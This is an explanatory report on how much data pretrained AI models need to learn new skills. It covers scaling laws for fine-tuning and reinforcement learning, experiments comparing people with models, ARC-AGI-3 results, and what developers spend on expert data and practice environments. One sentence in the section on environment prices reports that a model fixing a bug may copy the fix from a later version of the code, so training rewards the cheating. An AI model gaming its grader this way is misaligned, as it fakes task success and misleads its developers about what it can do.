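For the encyclopedia, the bracket in the loss formula falls from 7.54 for the earliest copy to 2.62 for the last, a ratio of 2.88. Raising that ratio to the power 1/0.123 gives about 5,400, the factor by which pretraining on 300 billion tokens instead of 0.5 billion would cut the task data needed. Unlimited further pretraining would cut it by only another 14%. The 5,400 figure is a long extrapolation, but the contrast between the two savings does not depend on its exact value.

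The mathematics papers are at the other extreme. Halving the remaining loss takes an enormous amount of task data, but that gap in loss is only about 0.2 before any fine-tuning, compared with 2.6 for the encyclopedia. Barnett's interval for the mathematics gap includes zero. A marginal count is low in cases like this because pretraining has already taught the model nearly everything the task requires. Where the gap is large, a developer who has pretrained for long enough gains more by collecting task data than by pretraining further, however cheap web text may be.

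Two of the results show that G does not always reflect the distance between the new task and the pretraining data. One is for a cat's genome, which is very different from English prose, yet its gap is among the smallest. Barnett's explanation is that the genome contains little for a language model to learn. Its irreducible loss, E, is 2.677, the highest of the five. Random digits would also have a small gap, since the model would only have to learn that they are random. A small gap can therefore mean either that the skill carries over or that there is hardly any skill to acquire.

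The Enron emails pose a harder problem, which Barnett does not discuss. Pythia's pretraining data contained them, so they should have almost no gap, but the fitted gap is 0.595, more than three times that of mathematics papers the model had never seen. Perhaps a 2.8-billion-parameter model is too small to retain the emails, in which case G partly measures model size. Barnett kept the size fixed and speculated that larger models have smaller gaps.

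### Later laws for fine-tuning

Work at Apple supports that guess, with some qualifications. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, trained models of 100 million to 2.7 billion parameters on general web text, then on one of 16 subject clusters drawn from it. Their law adds an extra loss to the irreducible one:

E_Δ = E_p · 1/(1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁) · 1/(1 + (D_k/D_s)^γ₂)

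D_k is the amount of specialised data, and the other symbols apart from N are fitted constants. General data does not appear in this term, so adding more of it cannot remove the extra loss, much as in Barnett's formula. But the term also shrinks as the model grows, so a large enough model could remove the extra loss without any specialised data.

Seto and colleagues chose this shape before fitting it, so the shrinking gap is partly an assumption. A law of this shape, fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, did predict the loss of the 2.7-billion-parameter model well, with an average error of 0.012. But the general corpus already contained every cluster, so the experiment provides little evidence about skills missing from the corpus.

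The 2021 formula has had mixed results outside text. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) refitted it to models that read heart traces and found that pretraining saved data on all six tasks, with the largest savings on tasks close to the pretraining. But the exponent on fine-tuning data was much smaller, at 0.42, for a distant task, the detection of structural heart disease. Hernandez and colleagues had found the reverse, a smaller exponent for closer pretraining data, and had proposed using the exponent to measure closeness. It cannot be used that way if the direction of the relationship changes with the subject.

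For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that pretraining data has the strongest influence on the final result, followed by model size and then fine-tuning data, which has a modest effect. One would expect this where gaps are small. The robot results look different. Generalist AI found that more pretraining raised success rates when its models had only 5.6 hours of task data, but the best results also used more than 550 hours of task data.

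The value of task data also depends on when the model is trained on it. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models pretrained with a small share of specialised data and then fine-tuned on it reached a lower loss than models trained on it only during fine-tuning. Developers can do this only for skills they anticipate before pretraining.

All of these language studies predict loss, and a lower loss need not mean a proportionate gain in what a model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on the link between loss and task performance in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that a linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases.

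### Laws for reinforcement learning

Hernandez and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning (RL), which developers now use to teach many skills. RL trains models on simulated tasks with automatic scoring, called RL environments, and the main resource it uses is often computation rather than examples.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted this law:

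log L = −k(N)·log D + E(N), where k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, D is the number of problems it practises on, and E(N) is the starting level for a model of size N. The slope k(N) measures how fast the model learns. It rises with size, so larger models need less practice, but it levels off towards K, and the gains were small beyond 32 billion parameters. Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

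The practice did not carry over to other subjects. Scores on coding and science questions barely changed, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. If that holds more widely, a developer can use the same pretraining for every area but has to pay for practice in each one separately.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, related pretraining and practice in a single law. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on records of human chess games, trained them on worked solutions, and then had them practise on puzzles, with a reward only for finding every move. Among models given the same amount of practice, ranking by loss after pretraining almost perfectly predicted ranking by puzzle score. Each tenfold increase in practice also raised the score more for models that had been pretrained on more games. A one-billion-parameter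 language model that practised mathematics showed the same pattern.

The second finding conflicts with Barnett's formula, in which more pretraining leaves less loss for task data to remove, so each tenfold increase in task data achieves less. The two studies use different measures, which may explain some of the conflict. Pretraining also supplies the first successes that reinforcement learning needs, because a model that never solves a puzzle gets no reward to learn from. But Shen and colleagues also found diminishing returns from pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to devote to practice rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew.

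These laws do not reliably predict results far beyond the runs used to fit them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions in mathematics were highly reliable at up to twice the computation used for the fit, but predictions in coding and planning were less so. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted results at up to 100 times the computation used for the fit, for programs that learned two video games from scratch. But in one of the games, the best model size did not rise steadily with computation, so they argue that a given environment may not have such a law.

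## How many examples does a pretrained model need to learn something new?

The transfer formulas predict how a model's loss falls as its developer adds task data, but nobody can place a person on the same curve. A direct comparison has to give people and a pretrained model the same new material and then test both. The few experiments of this kind suggest that the result depends on how the model receives the material. A model can need fewer examples than a person when they are in its input, but models fine-tuned on the same material have needed more examples than people and could do less with what they learned.

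### A made-up chess ranking

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, invented rankings of how well five famous Americans played chess. Presidents ranked first, third and fifth, with Einstein and Presley in between. Learners saw only eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders, so learners had to reverse what they had learned (is Einstein worse than Lincoln?) and connect separate facts (is Lincoln better than Kennedy?).

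The study compared 72 people with three open models of about 70 billion parameters each. People needed about ten rounds of the eight statements, or 80 statements, to get more than 90% right. Fine-tuned models needed 35 rounds, or 280 statements. Models that had the earlier statements and answers in their input needed two rounds, or 16 statements.

The fine-tuned models eventually got every original statement right but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. Over the whole test, they scored 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 73% when it did not. People scored 90% and 86%, respectively. Models given the facts in their input did better than the fine-tuned ones but worse than people, and they had particular trouble connecting facts when the ranking was surprising.

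Part of the human advantage came from combining the eight statements into a single ranking. Most participants reported having the whole ranking in mind by the time of the test, and they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the rest. One model answered almost perfectly when the experimenters wrote the ranking on a single line of its input, so it could use a ranking but had not put one together from the statements.

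The human scores leave out the 18 of 72 people who never learned the eight statements well enough, whereas every model learned them. The figure of 35 rounds depends on training settings the researchers picked after a brief search, so better settings might lower it. The failure on reversals is firmer evidence, because it remained after 75 rounds. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current one could probably solve such a small puzzle from its input.

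### What varied examples teach

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) asked whether the mix of training examples affects humans and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in the same way. Each trial showed a picture inside a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and the learner had to choose the digit that went with the central picture. The learner could memorize each picture's digit, or notice that the right digit always sat three places clockwise from the copy of the central picture in the ring.

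When all 150 training trials used different pictures, people learned the rule and got 86% right on new pictures, but could recall nothing. When one picture appeared in 139 of the 150 trials, they got 97% right from memory and only 17% on new pictures, where guessing would give 10%. Small transformers showed almost the same pattern. With a mixture of varied and repeated pictures, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 networks learned both the rule and the digits.

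The order of the trials affected people and networks differently, though. People who started with varied pictures were better at the rule than people who started with repeated ones, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. The networks lost whichever strategy they had learned first.

These results don't show which learner is more efficient. Each network trained on 5,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 640,000 sequences in total, over 4,000 times as many as a person saw. But the networks started from random weights, while the people had spent their lives looking at pictures and following rules. Like the driving comparison, this one sets a person's marginal count against a machine's total count.

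The experiment suggests why a pretrained model may need few examples to learn something new. A network learns to use its input when its training examples are too varied for memorization alone to work, and text from the web is extremely varied. Applying this to large language models is partly a guess, because the networks in the experiment were small and had no pretraining.

### The same facts in the input and in the weights

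In the chess experiment, models used facts better when the facts were in their input than when they were in their weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mostly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their datasets describes fictional celebrities, such as the director of a film that does not exist. The training text gives each name before its description, and the test gives the description and asks the model to pick the name from four options.

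With the whole dataset in its input, the model got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning on the same text, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. The original model scored close to chance, so these celebrities had not appeared in its earlier training.

The gap was smaller elsewhere. In an invented world of 110 categories with nonsense names, fine-tuned models got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the training text pointed to the same conclusion. When the text gave only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belonged to, putting everything in the input helped very little.

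Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training text and write out what followed from it, including reversals, then fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences. This often matched or beat in-context learning. The method takes extra computation but no additional outside facts, so the marginal count of human-supplied examples stays the same while the model learns much more from them.

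The same sentence works in the input but not as fine-tuning data because fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as it improves predictions of the training text. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" teaches a model to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but not to produce "Plato" when someone asks who taught Aristotle. If the sentence is in the input, the model can use all of it when answering, so it can find either name from the other.

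In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by training small networks on many codebooks, each of which assigned codes to 40 symbols. For some codebooks, the training text defined a code for every symbol but never used certain symbols in an encoded message. The networks could reproduce these definitions, and they could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in their input, but they almost always failed to do so from memory.

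Adding the relevant training document to the input solved the problem, but the experimenters chose the document, and a real system would have to find it. The document also helped only if the network had practised using its input. In a similar test on reversed facts, networks trained without such practice got about 12% right even with the document supplied. So a model has to learn in pretraining how to learn from a few examples in its input.

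In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts that the models did not know. The models could then recall 97% to 99.8% of the facts, but they could answer only 5% to 18% of questions that needed two facts in sequence. For example, to name a drug that targets a gene active in embryos, a model must recall which gene is active in embryos and then which drug targets that gene.

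A language model processes its input through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of the subject of the question from one layer into another and let the computation continue. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The copying adds no information, so the model must already have had the fact in a usable form, but in a layer where its reasoning did not pick it up. Fine-tuning tends to leave the fact there, because once the model can recite it, there is almost no error left to correct.

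These gains are an upper limit, since the researchers found the best layers by checking against the right answers. But they also built a training method that applies the same idea with fixed layers, and it nearly doubled two-step accuracy in one family of models.

Fine-tuning does better at other kinds of learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) created six languages whose grammars generate meaningless strings of symbols. They gave 18 models between 1 and 1,024 example strings and tested whether the models assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better in most models, but the two methods performed equally when the test used a different language from the examples. In-context learning results also varied much more with model size and with the language's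 symbols.

Ghosh and colleagues blame much of the earlier disagreement on uneven comparisons, such as fine-tuning for a single pass through the data. The tasks also differ: recognizing more strings of the same kind depends on learning a pattern, while reversing a fact or combining it with another requires access to the fact itself. The insurance firm with 10,000 tokens of old letters might do well to fine-tune a model on its house style and put the terms of a policy in the input. Anyone reporting a marginal count should therefore state which method it assumes and what the model has to do with the examples afterwards.

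### One grammar book

The best-known test of learning from a single document is Machine Translation from One Book. A model gets a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence on the web, in its input and has to translate sentences between Kalamang and English. Early results suggested that a model could learn a language by reading a description of it, as a linguist might.

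In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into its grammatical explanations and translated examples, and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part separately. They scored the translations out of 100 by how much their characters and words overlapped with a reference translation.

| Material in the input | Length (words and punctuation marks) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
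|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, a word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's sentence pairs, the word list and the same 400 pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The book's translated sentence pairs, which make up less than a fifth of it, provided nearly all of its benefit. Gemini translated into English slightly better with the pairs alone than with the whole book. It scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, but adding the book's word-by-word analyses to the pairs raised the score to 33.7 and cut the gap to 0.7. The researchers also fine-tuned a small translation model on the same pairs, and its score into Kalamang was within 0.2 points of Gemini's with the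 whole book.

So Gemini did learn something from only about 18,000 words of new material, which a person could read in an hour. But it learned from the examples and made little use of the explanations. It also didn't learn very much, since translations that score in the thirties and forties are far from reliable. The comparison with people is also weak because, as Aycock and colleagues point out, the person who took the original test may have learned from the test questions while taking it.

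Explanations can help if someone first turns them into examples. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes software that extracts rules from a grammar book and uses them to generate new translated sentences by swapping words. Across 32 configurations, this raised Kalamang scores by 2.0 points on average and by 8.8 at most. As with the written-out inferences about celebrities, the information was already in the text, but not in a form the model learned well from.

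Models can also get better at using a grammar and dictionary in general. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 23,587 translation pairs from other languages. Each input included relevant dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages, and the training rewarded translations close to the reference. The model's score on Kalamang, a language excluded from training, rose from 25.6 to 34.6 on a similar scale. Its average across five unseen languages rose from 18 to 27.

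Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs had the opposite effect, lowering the average to 9, although it gave better results on the languages in the training data. It seems to have taught the model those languages instead of how to use a dictionary.

For each Kalamang sentence, the input contained only five sentence pairs, a few dozen dictionary entries and sometimes a few pages of grammar. A marginal count that starts after training would include only this material. The 23,587 pairs belong in P, the general training, because they improved how the model handled languages that were not in those pairs.

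### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from experience instead of from text. Its simple puzzle games are played on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games so that prior knowledge would help as little as possible (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

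Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. (This is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. Many individual players failed.) The score compares how many actions a model takes with how many a fairly good human player took:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the person. The scoring is close to a pure marginal count, since it includes everything the model tries in an unfamiliar game but leaves out whatever came before.

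In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In a game with five levels, finishing only the introductory level at the human pace earns about 7%, so these models rarely did even that.

Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its reasoning from earlier moves and condense it when it became too long. With these settings, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

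ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It typically wrote down a game's rules in a compact shorthand it invented and used this to plan, much as the better learners in the chess experiment kept the whole ranking in mind. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December.

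By this measure, the best models now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than most people do. But the measure counts only moves, not the reasoning between them. Byrnes's objection about rehearsal in Atari programs applies here too, since a model that thinks through many possible moves before each real one is using computation to reduce the experience it needs.

This trade can work well. With notes only, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 against $48,000, because it took far fewer moves. Even the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes.

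### Robots and demonstrations

For robots, the usual unit is the demonstration, in which a person guides the robot through the task once. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could adapt to new tasks with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Robots can also learn from few demonstrations without pretraining. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues trained robot arms from about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, with no earlier robot data. The arms succeeded 80% to 90% of the time at tasks such as slotting in a battery.

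A robot that repeats one task on one bench can therefore have a low marginal count whatever its P. Pretraining helps more when the object, the room or the lighting changes, so a count of demonstrations is hard to interpret without a description of those changes. More task data still helps, as Generalist AI's results showed.

### Is it learning or recall?

The main objection to all these low counts is that the examples may only show a model which of its existing skills to use, a doubt Brown and colleagues raised about GPT-3.

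Some reported counts are also too low. Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that researchers often chose a prompt's wording by testing alternatives on a large set of labelled examples, then reported only the few examples that ended up in the prompt. Suppose the insurance firm shows its model ten letters, but chose the instructions by testing twenty versions on 500 others. The model has then benefited from 510 letters. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few examples, their methods did barely better than picking one at random.

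Human effort can also stand in for examples. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes hand-built software that gives a model strategies for the games. The software raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one public game, but left it at 0% in another. The people who wrote the software had done the learning, and what they had learned did not carry over to the second game.

Contamination, where the training data contains the test or something very like it, is a more direct form of the problem. The earlier ARC tests used grids that a model receives as digits, each standing for a colour on the human player's screen. The foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle of this kind without naming the test or the colours, and the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

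Keeping the test questions secret does not fully prevent this. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on those that pass, perhaps millions of times. Few kinds of puzzle would then be new to the model by the time of the test. The foundation believes this happened with the first two ARC tests, intentionally or not.

The same thing might have happened with ARC-AGI-3, since six months passed between its release and GPT-6 Astra's score. The foundation made this harder by publishing only 25 of the 135 games and giving the private ones largely different rules, so practice on the public games alone is unlikely to explain a score of 99.9%. Practice on a huge range of generated games could explain more of it, and OpenAI has not published what the model trained on.

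The controlled experiments answer the objection better because their material was new. No training corpus contained the ranking of presidents at chess, the fictional celebrities or Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages, and where researchers tested the model before training it on invented facts, it did no better than chance. Earlier exposure is harder to rule out with real languages. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) repeated the Kalamang test with Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, using a 373-page grammar that nobody had digitized before, so the book could not have been in any model's training data. But Kanuri has millions of speakers, so the training data could have included other text in the language.

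These experiments rule out recall of the facts, but the model may still have learned the skills needed to use them during pretraining. A model that reverses a made-up statement in its input has read many real statements in both directions. The people in the chess experiment had likewise been comparing things all their lives, and no adult could meet a standard that required learning without any help from earlier experience.

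In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had posed in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns networks of points and lines in which removing any single line never cuts off one part from another. It says that every such network has a set of loops that together run along each line exactly twice. Decades of work had produced no proof, so the model cannot have copied one.

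That is enough to refute the strongest form of the objection, on which a model can only reproduce solutions from its training data. But it is almost no evidence about learning from few examples. The problem comes with no examples to learn from, and the proof draws on definitions and techniques that fill textbooks and research papers, as well as on any reinforcement learning in mathematics the model had received. The marginal count measures how well a model handles material it has barely seen, whereas a result like this shows what it can do after extensive training on the relevant material.

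GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference. It had already solved open problems in mathematics when its low scores on simple grid games puzzled OpenAI's researchers, and nobody could have predicted those scores from its proofs. The researchers traced much of the trouble to the lost reasoning, so the scores were not a fair measure of how well it could learn.

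## Why do developers still buy so much data for each skill?

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, yet the companies that build such models still pay doctors, lawyers and engineers to write practice material for each profession. Patel takes this spending as evidence that even a pretrained model learns slowly, since companies wouldn't need to buy thousands of examples if a few were enough.

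In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Patel points out that an educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The skills can be very narrow, and one job advert asked for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files.

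Patel's "hundreds of experts" is an impression drawn from job adverts and the industry's revenue. Spending figures give a firmer idea of the scale.

### What developers spend

Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits experts for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that it has a network of more than 5 million experts and that its annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) passed $2 billion in June. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, about 91% of it from model developers, according to a financial document cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts. If they earn $100 an hour on average, that paid for about 4 million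 hours of work in six months, equivalent to some 4,000 people working full time.

Developers also buy RL environments for their models to practise in. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies about this market for Epoch AI, and collected these prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
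| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Much of the price of a task goes into making the grader hard to cheat. A model told to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the same code, and training would then reward the cheating.

At these prices, a $500,000 contract buys 250 to 2,500 tasks. Developers can get some tasks much more cheaply. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

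All this is still a small part of what training costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Mercor's annualized revenue from all its customers is about a sixteenth of that.

### Why practice takes so many attempts

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the training software gives the model the same task many times, say 64. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The software then adjusts the weights to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

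If all 64 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if they all pass. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 6%, and the computation spent on the other 94% of groups is wasted. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70%.

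Developers therefore need demonstrations as well as environments. A model that has never produced an acceptable securities filing can't improve by practising, so it first imitates filings written by experts until it occasionally gets one right. A junior lawyer also needs to see a few filings first, but not as many as hundreds of experts would write.

But the number of attempts is a poor measure of how much data the model needs, because an expert writes one task and the model produces all 64 attempts itself. Comparing those attempts with a student's one or two means comparing the model's computation with the student's data, while leaving out the student's thinking.

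A programmer who did ten exercises a week for ten years would complete about 5,000. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks, about five times as many. With 64 attempts at each task, the total is nearly 1.6 million attempts, about 300 times the programmer's total. The fivefold figure is the better comparison for outside data, but it excludes the vast amount of code in pretraining, and real bug fixes are often harder than exercises.

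Attempts are expensive, however. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, 500,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize, which sells environments, argues that developers who spend this much on computation should pay for better tasks. A developer with its own computers probably pays less than $15 per million tokens, but the computation could still cost more than the task.

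### How much a pass or a fail can teach

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result the model could have predicted contains less. If the model passes a fraction p of the time, one result contains on average

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits, and this is never more than one. A demonstration gives the model the right answer outright, which is worth −log₂ p bits. The less likely the model was to find the answer, the more the demonstration teaches. Patel's "bits per sample" argument compares the two, in the simplest case of an answer one token long:

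| Model's chance of success | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a pass or fail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 0.14 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

Above a 50% success rate, a pass or fail result gives more information. Patel argues that this helps little, because each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly as much computation as the one before, and most of those rises happen while the rate is still very low. But developers avoid the low success rates in the bottom rows of the table by using pretraining and demonstrations to get the model to about 2% before practice starts.

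Reinforcement learning yields less information per token as attempts get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord compared it with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, each token gives the model up to 16 bits at first and about 3 once it predicts well. A model practising hard mathematics may write over 10,000 tokens before it gets a pass or a fail, so it gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that an attempt runs to a million tokens. The model then gains under one bit per million tokens, roughly a three-millionth of what pretraining gives.

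Ord lists several reasons for caution. These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less in either kind of training. A grader can award partial marks, which carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use, while knowing whether a bug fix worked is nearly always useful. Patel similarly concedes that practice can teach a model to correct its own mistakes, a skill that finished text on the web rarely shows.

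A pretrained model may not need many bits. DeepSeek's 1.6 million attempts could supply at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got strong performance on some tasks by adding a 151-kilobyte program to a pretrained model. Their tasks were different, so the similar sizes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a low yield per token mainly increases the compute needed and doesn't limit how much a model can improve.

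The cost per bit may also be falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to related work by Ord, argues that public data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the method has probably become considerably more efficient since the first reasoning models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew the same conclusion in a response to Patel, mostly because developers have a strong incentive to improve the method, but conceded that there was no great public evidence.

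Greenblatt also doubts that people learn in a fundamentally different way from AI models. He thinks people learn a job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each result, but he sees both as differences of degree.

One remedy is to get more from each session of work. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes on-policy self-distillation. After a long session on a problem, a model has useful notes and corrections in its input. The developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without them. This gives a training signal on every token and needs no grader. The signal is less useful after the model without the notes makes its first mistake, because the rest of its attempt follows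 from that mistake.

### A cost paid once per skill

The amortized formula, P/K + a, has no good place for any of this. Putting the developer's practice tasks under a groups them with the sample letters that an insurance firm supplies, although the developer pays once and every new firm has to supply letters of its own. The formula needs another term, S, for the post-training that a developer buys for one skill:

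cost of a skill at one firm = P/K + S + a

All three have to be measured in money because S includes experts' fees, software and computation. Suppose pretraining costs $500 million and the model serves 10,000 skills. To teach it insurance correspondence, the developer buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, spends $2,400 on computation for each task, and pays $300,000 for a copy of an insurer's software. The firm then puts 10,000 tokens of letters into the model's input, at $15 per million tokens.

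| Term | Paid | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| P/K | once per model, divided among skills | $50,000 |
| S | once per skill | $3,700,000 |
| a | once per firm | $0.15 |

A developer has to spend $3.7 million to add this skill. Neither the marginal count of 15 cents nor the total count of about $504 million is a good guide to that figure. A second insurance firm would add only another 15 cents (plus its staff's time), because every copy of the model already has what S paid for. If pretraining were spread over 100 skills instead of 10,000, this skill's share would be $5 million, which is more than S.

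Some of S also outlasts the model. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, and that developers reuse such copies for later models and feed records of earlier attempts back into training. Developers have to pay for the computation again each time.

A rival may be able to avoid part of S through distillation, which means training on the answers of a model that already has the skill. Patel thinks this is why openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But several developers also buy from the same suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, a competitor of Mercor, sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments did much to improve those developers' models.

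At $3.7 million each, 10,000 skills would cost $37 billion, more than OpenAI planned to spend on all its training in 2026. Developers can't be buying every skill at that price, so models must get most of their skills from pretraining or from practice on other tasks.

### Does practice on one skill teach others?

Developers are betting that S will shrink as they add environments. Patel describes this as training a model on millions of tasks in thousands of varied environments, until it can work on an open-ended problem for weeks and pick up new skills along the way. Poor sample efficiency in training would then matter little, because the developer pays for the training once and the model learns quickly in use. New employees often take six months to become useful, and developers hope a model could hold the equivalent of those six months in its input.

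Patel doubts that developers believe this. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes teaching them Excel beforehand pointless, or they won't, and human-level AI is not close. The essay also cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the spending to expert systems, an older kind of AI for which specialists had to spell out their reasoning. Because AI again needed so much expert data, Millidge came to expect human-level AI slightly later.

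The dilemma is weaker than it looks because, even if a model could learn Excel at work, teaching it once is cheaper than having it learn again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one employer. A biologist he met at a dinner had been looking at slides to decide which dots were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to repeat the training for each one and then for the next small task, whereas a person can just be shown what to look for.

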